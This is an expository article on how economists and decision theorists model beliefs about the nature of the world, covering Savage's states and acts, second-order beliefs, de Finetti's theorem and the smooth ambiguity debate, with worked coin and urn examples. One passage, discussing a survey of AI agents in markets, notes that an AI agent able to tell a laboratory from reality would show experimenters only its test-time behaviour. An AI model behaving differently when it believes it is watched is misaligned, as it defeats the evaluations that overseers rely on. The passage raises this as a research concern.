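# Meta-level beliefs: how economists model what an agent believes about the nature of its world

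## What it means to have a belief about the nature of the world

In economics and decision theory, a belief is usually a probability, a weight between 0 and 1 that an agent gives to something it is unsure of, such as rain tomorrow. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Agents also hold, or behave as though they hold, more general beliefs about how the world works, such as whether the weather follows a fixed law, which law it follows, and whether they have thought of every possible kind of weather. A *meta-level belief* is a belief about what kind of world produces the outcomes an agent meets, including that world's laws, structure and possible events. The term is not standard. Economists and computer scientists study the subject under narrower headings, including second-order belief, model uncertainty, misspecification and self-locating belief.

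Such beliefs matter because two agents who agree about tomorrow can act differently next year. A farmer who thinks that three wet summers came from a fixed law will sow the usual crop again, while a neighbour who thinks the law has changed will not. Predicting what they will do requires knowing which farmer holds which belief. Economists ordinarily find out what people believe by looking at their bets, but that method works badly here.

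### Savage's framework

Most economic models of belief go back to the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, a book whose first edition came out in 1954, built a theory of decision from states, consequences and acts. A *state of the world* is a description that leaves out nothing relevant to the decision. The "world" can be as small as one egg, which is either rotten or good. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person deciding. An act attaches one consequence to each state, so a whole act fits on one line of a table. Here is a bet on tomorrow's weather:

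| Act | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bet | win $10 | lose $5 |
| Decline | nothing | nothing |

Suppose the agent values every dollar alike, gives rain the probability *p*, and is offered a bet that wins $10 if it rains and loses $5 if it doesn't. The bet is worth 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) dollars on average, which is above zero when *p* is greater than 1/3. If the agent accepts, an observer learns that *p* is at least 1/3. The observer can then find *p* by raising the possible loss until the agent is indifferent between accepting and refusing. If that happens at a loss of *L* dollars, *p* is *L*/(10 + *L*).

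That calculation took the value of money for granted. Formenti (2026), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, points out that a willingness to bet depends on both beliefs and tastes, so neither can be inferred from the bet alone. Savage showed that both can be inferred from a person's preferences among acts. If those preferences meet his postulates, there is exactly one probability *p* over the states, and one utility function *u*, such that the person ranks every act *f* by its expected utility, ∫*u*(*f*) d*p*. The utility function is a numerical scale of how good each consequence is, and is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The probability *p* is a *first-order belief*, which is a probability distribution over a list of states of the world that the modeller has fixed beforehand.

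A weather forecaster might believe that it will rain tomorrow. That claim corresponds to one column of the table. The forecaster's first-order belief assigns it a probability, and tomorrow's weather determines who wins a bet on it.

"Rain follows a stable law" is about whatever fills in the columns day after day. Marinacci (2015), in *Model Uncertainty*, studies decision problems in which some natural or social mechanism generates the states and the decision maker may not know the mechanism. He separates uncertainty about the state, given a model, from uncertainty about which model is right. One hypothesis about how states and observations arise is a *world model*. (AI developers use the same words for a kind of trained system, which is a different thing.)

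The belief "My list of possible weather is complete" is about the table's columns. If the table has no column for a tornado, it lists no consequences for acts in a tornado, and *p* has no number for it. The list of laws can also be incomplete. *Misspecification* means that the true process is not among the world models an agent considers. A missing column always implies misspecification, because a law that sometimes yields a tornado cannot be a distribution over "rain" and "no rain" alone. Misspecification can also occur without a missing column, when an agent lists every kind of weather but considers only wrong laws for it.

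### Three meanings of "higher-order belief"

Researchers use "higher-order belief" to mean at least three different things, so it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about another.

It can mean a probability over world models. Van Oosten and Wang (2026), in *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics*, call each candidate distribution over states a first-order model and a probability measure over the candidates a second-order model. The prior and the posterior of Bayesian statistics (the weights on hypotheses before and after seeing data) are both examples. The usual name for such a measure, when an agent holds it, is *second-order belief*. If π(*m*) is the weight on world model *m*, and *m*(rain) is the chance of rain according to *m*, the agent can average:

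P(rain) = Σ π(*m*) · *m*(rain), summed over all world models *m*.

The result is an ordinary probability over states, the *predictive belief*.

It can also mean a belief about what other agents believe. Ann thinks that Bob expects rain, Bob has a view about what Ann thinks, and so on. Game theorists call this a *belief hierarchy*. These beliefs need not concern the laws of the weather, about which Ann and Bob may both be certain.

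A belief about the structure of the world can also take a form other than a probability. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (2020) studies decision makers who posit a set of models from what they know but fear that none of them is correct. A second-order belief over that set can't express this fear, because the weights on the models add up to 1 and leave no probability for all of them being wrong.

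Meta-level belief, as defined above, includes the probabilities an agent assigns to world models and its beliefs about structure. It mostly excludes beliefs about other agents' beliefs, except when the world consists partly of other minds, because a world model must then include a hypothesis about how those minds work. For example, someone who writes rules for AI agents without knowing what the agents believe needs such a hypothesis.

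### Putting the law into the state

Savage foresaw the objection that his table assumes the person knows what each act leads to in each state, when people often don't. In his example, a wife has just broken five good eggs into a bowl for an omelet, and her husband offers to finish it. A sixth egg, still unbroken, may be rotten, and the husband may not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. Savage's answer was to add states. The egg is either good or rotten, and one rotten egg either does or doesn't spoil the omelet, which makes four states. The husband's uncertainty about the rule is then treated in the same way as his uncertainty about the egg. Savage thought that this worked in every case, though he allowed that a thorough analysis "might not be trivial".

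Economists use the device all the time, and it is easy to carry over to the weather. Suppose a forecaster considers two laws, one under which each day has a 90% chance of rain and one under which it has 10%, and finds them equally likely. A state is now a pair, a law and tomorrow's weather:

| | Rain | No rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 90% law holds | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| The 10% law holds | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
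| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

A single probability distribution over four states represents both beliefs. The right-hand column gives the second-order belief, which is about the law, and the bottom row gives the predictive belief, which is about tomorrow. Formally, the two are the same kind of belief.

Somebody drew up this list too, and it may be incomplete. It has two laws, and neither lets the chance of rain drift from decade to decade. The modeller can add a law that does, but the same doubt then applies to the list of three. Neither the short table nor the long one has a state for whether the list is complete. Omitting a law also has a lasting effect. By Bayes' rule, the weight on a law *m* after an observation *x* is P(*x* | *m*)π(*m*)/P(*x*), where π(*m*) is the starting weight. Savage notes that if the starting weight is zero, no evidence can ever raise it. The same is true of a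 law that the agent never listed. Years of drifting rainfall will shift weight back and forth between the 90% law and the 10% law but never move any to the drifting one.

Savage considered whether a list could be long enough to leave nothing out. His examples of "worlds" range from a single egg to the entire history of the universe, past and future. He was tempted to adopt the history of the universe as the world once and for all, but decided against it because the idea is vague and he suspected that nobody could make it precise without losing its universality.

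### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage distinguished the *small worlds* in which people actually make decisions from a *grand world* in which a person would choose, once, how to live. A small world is derived from a larger one by ignoring some distinctions between its states. For example, suppose a dozen eggs include only one brown egg. In a small world containing just that egg, "the brown egg is rotten" fully describes one state. In the world of all twelve eggs, the same description covers 2¹¹ (2,048) states, one for each possible combination of good and rotten eggs among the other eleven.

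Savage used two proverbs to explain the limits of his theory. "Look before you leap" asks a person to foresee every policy and every state of the world and to decide now. He defended this as the right subject for a theory but called it ridiculous if carried to its extreme, since even planning a picnic that way is beyond human powers. In practice, people follow "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" and shrink the problem until they can look before they leap. Savage had no general rule for choosing this simplified problem, or "small world", and left the choice to judgment and experience. *Making decisions in large worlds* uses the proverbs to argue that Bayesian decision theory is valid only in small worlds, and that a general account of rational decision has to go beyond it.

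Consequences, like states, are simplified in a small world. A consequence treated as certain there is really an act whose results are uncertain in the grand world. In Savage's example, Jones chooses between a sedan, a convertible and a thousand dollars as if each were a definite enjoyment, though the worth of the convertible depends on whether Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, whether anyone in the family falls ill, and whether prices rise.

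Savage proved that inferring beliefs from choices can give the wrong answer even when a person's choices in a small world satisfy all of his postulates. The choices then yield a unique probability, but it can differ from the person's probability for the same events in the grand world. He called such a small world a pseudo-microcosm. Two states are enough to show the arithmetic, although the postulates need infinitely many. Suppose an agent gives rain a probability of 1/2, and the prize in every bet is a taxi voucher worth 3 units of utility on a wet day and 1 on a dry day. "Voucher if it rains" is worth 1.5 on average and "voucher if it stays dry" is worth 0.5. An observer who treats the voucher as one fixed prize will conclude that the agent's probability of rain is 1.5/(1.5 + 0.5), or 3/4. Savage thought the danger of being misled in this way was remote. Lottery numbers, for instance, have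 no bearing on what a car is worth to its winner. But he could find no way to test for a pseudo-microcosm without detailed knowledge of the grand world, and he took that as a reason for caution.

The belief that one's list is complete is therefore a belief about how a small world fits into a larger one, and no probability inside the small world can represent it. Formenti makes the same connection, using terms that follow a classification by Hansen and Marinacci. An agent facing *ambiguity* doesn't know which of a set of models is right but expects that enough evidence would show which one is. An agent worried about *misspecification* doesn't assume this. Formenti compares the difference to the one between the small world, which the agent has spelled out, and the grand world, which it has not.

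### Why such beliefs are hard to infer from choices

It is hard to say what it means to hold a meta-level belief, because there may never be a bet that settles whether the belief is true, the world does not repeat, and different meta-level beliefs can lead to the same predictive belief.

The bet on rain worked because everybody would know by tomorrow night who had won. A bet on "rain follows a stable law" can't be settled this way, because any finite record of wet and dry days is compatible with a stable law and also with one that changes slowly or will change next year. A bet on "my list is complete" would be lost if a tornado came, but it could never be declared won. The problem doesn't appear in Savage's formalism, because an act there is any function from states to consequences, whether or not anyone could find out which state obtains and pay accordingly. The formalism therefore allows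 the agent to choose between "$10 if the 90% law holds" and "$10 if the 10% law holds", even though nobody can offer it that choice.

Savage took a reply from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. A statement about an unknown law can often be read as shorthand for a statement about long runs of observable events. On this view, being sure that a coin's chance of heads is at most one half means giving a run of *n* heads a probability of at most 1/2ⁿ, for every *n*. (The view requires that only the number of heads and tails matter to the agent, not their order.) The agent can bet on each of those runs, so a belief about a law does show up in choices, provided the coin is tossed often enough.

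The second part of the difficulty is that repeated observations are not always available. Savage showed that a person who weighs several hypotheses and sees more and more independent observations will almost certainly come to put nearly all the weight on the true one, provided that it started with a weight above zero and no two hypotheses give the observations the same probabilities. Coin tosses meet these conditions, and days of rain may come close. But the climate of a planet over its whole history happens once, as does a war or the arrival of a new technology. For such problems, as Formenti reports, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler argue that an agent with neither frequencies nor a real symmetry to go on has no ground for any particular prior, and may be more rational to admit this than to pick one for coherence. If they are right, the observer may be looking for a probability over world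 models that the agent does not have.

The forecaster who is split evenly between the 90% law and the 10% law has the same predictive belief about tomorrow as a colleague who is certain of a 50% law. Both put the chance of rain at one half. If they rank bets by expected utility and have the same tastes, they will make the same choices among bets on whether it rains tomorrow. In a similar example from Savage, a person is sure that the first toss of a penny has an even chance of heads, but may also be convinced that it is a trick penny that always falls heads or always falls tails.

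If days are independent given the law, bets on two days can distinguish the forecasters, but bets on a single day cannot. The colleague gives two wet days in a row a probability of 0.25. The divided forecaster gives them ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41. After one wet day, she puts the chance of another at 0.82, while he keeps it at 0.50. No number of days can distinguish two world models that give the same probability to everything an agent will ever observe.

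One reason Savage gave for not using second-order probabilities was that an agent could average them into a single composite probability and use that instead, as Max Woodbury had pointed out to him. Savage had wanted a way to express that people are surer of some of their probabilities than of others, and assigning probabilities to probabilities had seemed the natural way to do it. He did not think adding a third level, or an endless series of levels, would help.

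The objection is sound for an agent who averages. Van Oosten and Wang give a modern version of the result, showing that an agent that holds a second-order belief but ranks acts by their expected value, averaged over the models, makes the same decisions as one that holds only the predictive belief. Other agents do more than average. In a model due to Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, which Formenti describes, the agent first works out the expected utility of an act under each world model and then penalises acts whose expected utilities differ widely between models. The divided forecaster would then value a bet on rain less than her colleague does, and her choices would reflect some of her second-order belief. An observer may still be unable to recover the whole belief, because there are proofs that more than one belief can fit an agent's choices. Economists use the term *identification* for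 the case where only one belief fits the choices or data observed.

### Beliefs as summaries of behaviour

Economists commonly infer an agent's beliefs from its choices, without making claims about what goes on in its head. Savage insisted that a person's preferences be determined by what the person would decide, and he distrusted answers to introspective questions. Under his theorem, someone who keeps to the postulates acts as if maximising expected utility relative to a particular assignment of probabilities. *Information Theory for Agents in Artificial Intelligence, Psychology, and Economics* explains that an observer infers the utility function from consistent choices, and that the function need not exist anywhere in the agent. The same is true of the probabilities. An *as-if belief* is a probability ascribed to an agent because it summarises the agent's behaviour, with no claim about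 inner states. This lets one theory cover people, firms and software, and it avoids the dispute over whether language models (AI systems trained to predict and produce text) have beliefs at all. But when two second-order beliefs summarise the same behaviour equally well, someone who uses "belief" to mean only a summary has no further fact to distinguish them, and must either count them as one belief or look for evidence other than choices.

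Economists who write about AI agents have so far addressed only part of this topic. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) survey what happens when AI systems that plan and act by themselves take part in markets and firms. They discuss belief briefly, mostly to note what is unknown. They find relatively little work on whether AI systems have stable beliefs, whether those beliefs are calibrated (so that things given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time), and how the systems revise them in response to new data. They also list higher-order beliefs among the unknowns, using the game theorist's definition of beliefs about others' beliefs. They do not list beliefs about the laws or structure of an agent's environment.

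Hadfield and Koh cite several experiments in which language models chose in ways consistent with expected-utility maximisation, which is the kind of evidence that justifies attributing as-if beliefs to them. But they don't conclude that economists can put AI agents into existing models just by changing the label. Other work disputes that language models have stable preferences, which Savage's method requires. On one set of tests of economic reasoning, the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, scored only 33% better than guessing. That score doesn't show how well the systems of 2026 would do, and Hadfield and Koh themselves warn that findings about one generation may not hold for the next. Their more durable reason is that nobody can be sure what a trained system is optimising. An observer who doesn't know an agent's goals can't easily separate its beliefs from its tastes by watching its choices,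 which is the problem Savage's theorem was meant to solve.

The survey does discuss one kind of meta-level belief, in two footnotes to a discussion of games. A *self-locating belief* is a belief about which of several similar situations one is in. Hadfield and Koh raise it for agents with imperfect memory, which may be unable to tell an earlier point in a game from a later one, and they note that philosophers and economists disagree about what such an agent ought to believe. In the other footnote, they write that AI agents will be unable to distinguish the laboratory from the real world "for the foreseeable future", so an experimenter can give them stakes that look real. They offer no measurement to support their claim that agents can't tell the difference. This claim matters because an agent that could tell would show the experimenter only what it does when it believes it is in a laboratory.

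## When choices reveal a belief about a coin's unknown bias

A coin with an unknown bias is one of the simplest subjects for a meta-level belief. The bias is the chance of heads, so each world model is a single number between 0 and 1, and a second-order belief is a distribution over those numbers. How much a person's bets on the coin reveal about that distribution depends on how many tosses the bets cover, how the person treats uncertainty about the bias, and what observers assume about the person's tastes. Observers have to make an assumption about tastes even when they infer ordinary beliefs, such as beliefs about rain.

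### When a dollar is worth more in some states

Savage's theorem assigns exactly one probability to a person whose choices meet his postulates, but only under the assumption that a prize has the same utility in every state. Suppose a clerk and a cyclist bet on tomorrow's weather. The clerk gives rain a probability of 1/2 and values a dollar equally in any weather. The cyclist gives rain a probability of 1/4 but values money more on wet days, when she has to take a taxi.

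| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Clerk's probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Clerk's utility from a dollar | 1 | 1 |
| Cyclist's probability | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Cyclist's utility from a dollar | 2 | 2/3 |
| Probability times utility, for either | 1/2 | 1/2 |

A bet's expected utility depends only on the products in the last row. The clerk and the cyclist have the same products, so they rank every bet in the same order. Halving the probability of rain while doubling the utility of money in the rain leaves the product unchanged. With suitable utilities, any probability of rain strictly between 0 and 1 would fit the same choices.

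The cyclist meets all of Savage's postulates, because they restrict only choices and she chooses exactly as the clerk does. The theorem therefore assigns her a probability of 1/2 for rain, which is not what she believes. The taxi vouchers in the earlier example misled an observer for the same reason. The observer could have fixed that by switching to cash, but here the cash itself is misleading.

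To tell the two apart, an observer needs evidence besides their choices among bets. In *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983) also use the choices a person would make if the states had hypothetical probabilities, and require the person's actual preferences to be consistent with those choices. If the observer asked the cyclist to imagine that rain and no rain were equally likely, she would pay three times as much for a dollar on a wet day as for a dollar on a dry one, since 2 is three times 2/3. In her real choices she values the two dollars equally, so the observer can conclude that she thinks rain is a third as likely as no rain, which makes its probability 1/4.

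According to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), the 1983 system doesn't guarantee a unique answer because it depends on an arbitrary choice of the hypothetical probability, but another system, which Karni and Schmeidler first designed, does. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) generalises their result, using preferences among lotteries over pairs of a state and a prize, such as a 30% chance of "rain and $10". Nobody can run that lottery, because nobody can set the chance of rain. So the observer has to ask people what they would do in situations that can't arise, whereas Savage had wanted to base beliefs on real decisions.

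For the rest of the coin example, assume that a dollar is worth the same whichever way the coin lands and whatever its bias.

### How many tosses it takes

Ann is sure a coin is fair. Bob, like the person in Savage's penny example, thinks it is a trick coin, equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Suppose both rank bets by expected utility, with utility equal to the number of dollars. As with the two rain forecasters, we need a bet on two trials together to tell their beliefs apart. Each will pay up to 50 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the next toss is heads. For a bet that pays $1 if the next two tosses are both heads, Ann will pay up to 25 cents and Bob up to 50.

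If a coin has bias θ and its tosses are independent given θ, the chance of *n* heads in a row is θⁿ. Someone unsure about θ averages θⁿ over her second-order belief, and statisticians call that average the *n*th moment of the belief. The probability of any other sequence of *n* tosses also expands into powers of θ no higher than θⁿ. A head followed by a tail, for example, has probability θ(1 − θ), or θ − θ², so its average is the first moment minus the second. Bets on *n* tosses therefore reveal the first *n* moments of a belief about the bias, and nothing else about it.

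Two more bettors show how little that can be. Carla thinks every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Dev thinks that the bias is either about 0.211 or about 0.789, with equal probability. Here is the chance that each of the four gives to a run of heads:

| | 1 head | 2 heads | 3 heads | 4 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann (surely fair) | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Bob (two heads or two tails) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
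| Carla (every bias equally likely) | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.200 |
| Dev (0.211 or 0.789) | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.194 |

Carla thinks every bias is possible and Dev rules out all but two, yet they agree about every bet on one, two or three tosses. They first disagree when a bet depends on four tosses. For a bet that pays $1 if all four land heads, Carla would pay up to 20 cents and Dev up to about 19.4 cents, so an observer would have to measure their limits to within about half a cent to tell them apart.

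Ann's and Bob's beliefs about θ are unusual because bets on two tosses determine them completely. Ann's prices for one head and for two heads imply that her belief has no spread, so she is certain the coin is fair. Bob gives no chance to a head followed by a tail, so he is certain the coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. No finite number of tosses is enough to determine a belief like Carla's, which covers a whole range of biases.

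### De Finetti's theorem

An endless series of tosses does determine the belief. De Finetti proved this without even assuming that the person has ever thought about a bias. His theorem starts from beliefs about the tosses themselves. A person's belief is *exchangeable* if it meets the condition mentioned earlier, that only the number of heads and tails in a run matters to her and not their order. If her belief about an infinite series is exchangeable, there is exactly one distribution π over biases such that, for every *n* and *k*,

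P(a given sequence of *n* tosses with *k* heads) = ∫ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dπ(θ).

She bets as if the coin had a fixed bias she didn't know and π were her second-order belief about it. π is an as-if belief in the strict sense, because the theorem derives the bias from her beliefs about heads and tails.

The series has to be infinite, or her beliefs about short runs must at least extend consistently to runs of any length. Suppose a bag holds one red ball and one black ball, and somebody draws both. Red-black and black-red each have a probability of 1/2, so the order makes no difference. But the two draws can never match, whereas a coin of any bias has some chance of landing the same way twice, so no distribution over biases fits these beliefs.

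Exchangeability is a belief about how the tosses are produced. Someone who suspects that the coin is wearing down will treat later heads as better evidence about the next toss than earlier ones, so the theorem in this form won't apply to her. An observer can check for this to some extent by offering bets on the same results in different orders. The theorem lets the observer infer what a person believes about the coin's bias, provided that she bets as though the bias is fixed.

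### The smooth ambiguity model

A war or the arrival of a new technology can't be repeated many times like a coin toss. A bet on a single event can still reveal something about a person's second-order belief if the person does more than average over world models. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described choices suggesting that many people do. *A Paradox for the "Smooth Ambiguity" Model of Preference* (Epstein, 2010) uses a version with an urn that holds three balls. One is red, and each of the others is blue or green. People tend to prefer $100 on red to $100 on blue, but they also prefer $100 on "blue or green" to $100 on "red or green". No first-order belief fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more probable than blue and the second requires the reverse.

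Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed the rule mentioned earlier, which penalises acts whose expected utilities differ between world models. It allows for such choices. The person puts the expected utility under each world model through an increasing function φ before averaging over the models:

V(*f*) = Σ π(*m*) · φ( Σ *m*(*s*) · *u*(*f*(*s*)) )

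The inner sum runs over the states *s* and the outer sum over the world models *m*. As before, π(*m*) is the weight on a model, and *u*(*f*(*s*)) is the utility of what the act *f* yields in state *s*. The penalty arises because φ is concave, which means it flattens out as it rises. Economists call the dislike behind this penalty *ambiguity aversion*.

Let φ be the square root, and take a bet that pays $1 if a single toss lands heads. Ann has one world model, under which the bet has an expected utility of 0.5, so V is √0.5, or about 0.71. A sure 50 cents has the same V, so the bet is worth 50 cents to her. Bob gives equal weight to two models, one in which the coin has two heads and one in which it has two tails. The bet has an expected utility of 1 under the first and 0 under the second, so V is ½√1 + ½√0, or 0.5. A sure 25 cents has the same V, because √0.25 is 0.5, so the bet is worth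 25 cents to him. With this φ, Ann and Bob value a bet on a single toss differently, even though they agree that the chance of heads is one half.

By symmetry, Bob will also pay only 25 cents for a bet on tails, although the two bets together are certain to pay $1. An observer who treated his prices as probabilities would get two numbers that add up to one half instead of one.

If φ is linear, Bob goes back to paying 50 cents. A linear function of an average equals the average of the function, so φ has no effect on the ranking and the two sums combine into one, the bet's expected utility under the predictive belief. As Epstein notes, any two second-order beliefs with the same mean then represent the same preferences. Ann's and Bob's beliefs have the same mean for a single toss but different means for sequences of two tosses, which is why bets on two heads could distinguish them even when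 φ is linear.

With other shapes of φ, choices reveal more about the belief, but not necessarily all of it. Suppose that φ(*t*) = *t* − *t*²/4, which rises at a decreasing rate as *t* goes from 0 to 1. For bets on one toss, V then depends only on the first two moments of the belief about the bias. Carla and Dev share those moments, so they would value every such bet alike. With this φ, bets on one toss reveal as much about the belief as bets on two tosses would with a linear φ.

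An observer also can't tell from Bob's price alone how much of it comes from his belief and how much from his φ. Someone who thinks the bias is equally likely to be 6.7% or 93.3%, and whose φ is the logarithm, would also value the bet on heads at √(0.067 × 0.933) dollars, or 25 cents. Her belief is less extreme than Bob's, but she dislikes ambiguity more. More bets with different stakes would narrow the possibilities, but Epstein calls it well known that preferences among ordinary acts alone don't determine π and φ uniquely.

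### Bets on the world model itself

Klibanoff and colleagues got a unique answer by adding bets that pay according to which world model is right, which they call second-order acts. In an earlier version with the same title, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) explain the three assumptions behind the rule. First, the person maximises expected utility over lotteries with known odds, which reveals *u*. Second, she maximises expected utility over second-order acts, which reveals π and another utility function, *v*, for uncertainty about world models. Third, she treats an ordinary act as equivalent to a certain second-order act. If a given world model were right, the ordinary act would be a lottery, and the second-order act pays the sure sum she values as much as that lottery. The function φ turns *u* into *v*.

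In Bob's case, the extra bets would be "$1 if the coin has two heads" and "$1 if it has two tails". If he is indifferent between them, π assigns probability one half to each coin, and the sure amount he would take instead of either bet shows how concave φ is.

In one of their examples, a manager hears different probabilities of success from several experts and has a view about how much to trust each. A second-order act would pay according to which expert is best informed. The manager might think that one expert has a 20% chance of being the best, but regard that 20% as a much poorer guess than the 20% printed on a lottery ticket. She would then be more cautious about the experts than about the ticket, which in the model means *v* is more concave than *u*.

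The uniqueness again depends on tastes staying fixed. If φ could differ between world models, an observer could halve the weight on one model and double φ under it without changing any predicted choice, as with the cyclist and the rain.

### Epstein's objection and the reply

Epstein doubted that people who dislike ambiguity in ordinary bets would not mind it when they bet on the law. He added a second urn that determines the contents of Ellsberg's urn. It holds three balls, one labelled *r* and the others labelled *b* or *g* in unknown proportion. If a ball drawn from it is labelled *r*, Ellsberg's urn gets one red, one blue and one green ball. If the label is *b*, the urn gets one red ball and two blue, and if it is *g*, one red and two green. People can bet on the colour of a ball from Ellsberg's urn or on the label, which amounts to betting on the world model.

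A person who prefers red to blue because she doesn't know how many blue balls there are has the same reason to prefer *r* to *b*. But the smooth model, as Epstein applies it, assumes expected utility for bets on the labels, which rules out the full pattern of Ellsberg's choices there. He thought that, if anything, the case for that pattern should be stronger for the labels than for the balls, because the person knows nothing about the split between *b* and *g*, whereas the rules guarantee that blue has a chance of at least 1/9.

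The objection matters for measuring beliefs because π comes from the bets on labels. If people are averse to ambiguity when betting on labels too, we can't infer their probabilities from those bets. Epstein added that people outside laboratories rarely make such bets. Somebody who buys a share, for example, is betting on its returns, not on which probability law governs them.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, replied that Epstein had used too short a list of states. His list has the three colours, and nothing in it represents the information that people have about the labels. They made each state a pair, a label and a colour, which is Savage's device of putting the rule into the state. They also doubled the number of balls in the label urn to six, two of them labelled *r*. Five compositions of that urn are then possible, and each is a world model:

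| Labels *b* and *g* in the urn | Chance of *r* | Chance of *b* | Chance of blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5/9 |
| 3 and 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 4/9 |
| 2 and 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 2/9 |
| 0 and 4 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/9 |

Each column averages 1/3 if the five compositions are equally likely, but the columns differ in spread, and a concave φ penalises spread. If φ is the square root, a $1 bet on *r* is worth 33 cents, one on blue 31 cents and one on *b* 25 cents. The person now avoids ambiguity in both urns, and more strongly in the one she knows less about, as Epstein said she should.

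They answered a related objection in the same way. Epstein had argued that extra information about the labels would sometimes leave π unchanged, so a modeller could explain the change in a person's bets only by changing φ. Then φ wouldn't be a stable trait that economists could measure with urns and use to study financial markets. With the longer list, news that the urn holds at least one *b* and one *g* removes the first and last rows. The bet on blue rises from 31 to 33 cents, and φ stays the same.

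Epstein had partly foreseen this answer. He argued that if the label urn exists only in a person's head, a modeller who is free to lengthen the list of states can always keep the person's choices from refuting the assumption about second-order acts. Klibanoff and colleagues answered that the assumption can be tested when both urns are physical, and that a model may have some implications that can't be tested in some settings. They also said that the modeller can't choose the states freely, because the list must include whatever relevant information the person has.

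The reply works well for urns, where the experimenter has given people the information and can write it down. It works less well for someone observing an investor or a government. Epstein's three states and the longer list of pairs imply different things about the same bets, so before inferring π the observer has to know which list the person has in mind, which is itself a meta-level belief.

Another of Epstein's thought experiments bears on whether the weights in π affect choices. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rival *multiple-priors* model uses a set of world models without weights and judges each act by its lowest expected utility across the set. Suppose Bob has two trick coins, each with either two heads or two tails, independently of the other. Under the smooth model with a square root, betting $1 on heads with one coin is worth 25 cents to him, while betting 50 cents on heads with each coin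 is worth about 36 cents, because splitting the stake makes the extreme results less likely. Somebody who considers only the worst case values both bets at nothing. Epstein found it natural that spreading a bet over unrelated urns should have no value. Klibanoff and colleagues found the opposite natural, and they cite an experiment by Cubitt, van de Kuilen and Mukerji that found evidence that ambiguity-averse people do value the spread.

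### Recovering the belief from ordinary bets

In *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, Denti and Pomatto (2022) infer which world models the person considers, what weight each has, and what φ is from preferences among ordinary acts, without a separate set of bets on world models. This requires the set of world models to be *identifiable*, meaning that the person must believe some observation would show her which model is true. Formally, there must be a function *k* from states to world models such that every model *m* in the set gives probability 1 to the states where *k* = *m*.

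A single toss fails this test because both a fair coin and a two-headed coin can land heads. An infinite series of tosses passes, with the long-run share of heads as *k*. Denti and Pomatto describe this kind of unlimited random sampling in their supplement as a standard case in statistics. Repetition isn't essential, because in another of their examples someone can check an urn's contents after the draw. Bob could likewise turn his coin over, provided his states of the world include what is on each side.

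Their inference uses Savage's sure-thing principle. An event satisfies the principle if the ranking of any two acts that give the same prizes outside the event doesn't depend on what those shared prizes are, and if the same holds for the event's complement. In Ellsberg's urn, "the ball is red or blue" fails. People prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue when both pay nothing on green, but the preference reverses when both also pay $100 on green. If the urn's contents are part of the state, however, "the urn holds no green ball" satisfies the principle for someone who follows the smooth rule, because she applies φ to each composition separately. Denti and Pomatto prove that, leaving aside events of probability zero, the events that satisfy the principle are exactly the ones that would settle which world model is true, so an observer can identify the hypotheses a person has in mind from her choices.

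Once the observer knows those events, only one second-order belief fits the choices, and φ is unique apart from its zero and unit. If φ is a straight line, however, the choices reveal only the predictive belief. The proof also requires that no single world model have positive weight, much as Savage's postulates require events that a person can divide ever more finely. Carla's belief meets this condition, but Ann's and Bob's don't.

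The result answers some of Epstein's criticism. The person still acts on ordinary probabilities when she bets on events that would settle the law, but her own choices, rather than the modeller, now determine which events those are. The theorem still has to assume she believes that something would settle the matter. Denti and Pomatto note that a policymaker faced with climate change may have no idea which facts would resolve her uncertainty, and they suggest that other models may suit her better. Their method also uses preferences among acts that depend on the settling observation. For the coin, that observation may be the long-run share of heads in an infinite series of tosses, so nobody would ever be able to pay out a bet on it.

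Investors' trades are a more ordinary source of evidence. Polemarchakis, Selden and Song (2025), in *Identification of smooth ambiguity*, study someone who trades financial assets over two dates to maximise a smooth ambiguity utility, in a market where not every risk can be traded away. They give sufficient conditions for identifying the person's preferences from their demand for consumption and assets. If these conditions hold, an economist could infer the preferences without observing bets on laws, which Epstein points out nobody makes in the field. But the economist would need to know how demand responds across many prices and incomes, which a record of a few trades doesn't show.

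### Experiments on compound lotteries

All this assumes that Bob pays less than Ann because he doesn't know which coin he has. He might instead dislike or misjudge any two-stage gamble. Suppose he learns that someone chose between the two-headed and the two-tailed coin by a fair draw. The bet on heads is then a *compound lottery*, a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries, with known odds throughout. Multiplying the odds gives heads a chance of one half, and economists say that someone who treats the bet as equivalent to a one-stage gamble with that chance *reduces* the compound lottery. If Bob still pays only 25 cents, his price isn't evidence about what he believes.

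Epstein argued that the smooth model implies this mistake. If an announcement only confirms the weights a person already had, π and φ stay the same, and so do her choices. Klibanoff and colleagues disagreed. They argued that someone who knows the odds of the draw has only one world model left, so φ has nothing to penalise. On their account, Bob should go up to 50 cents.

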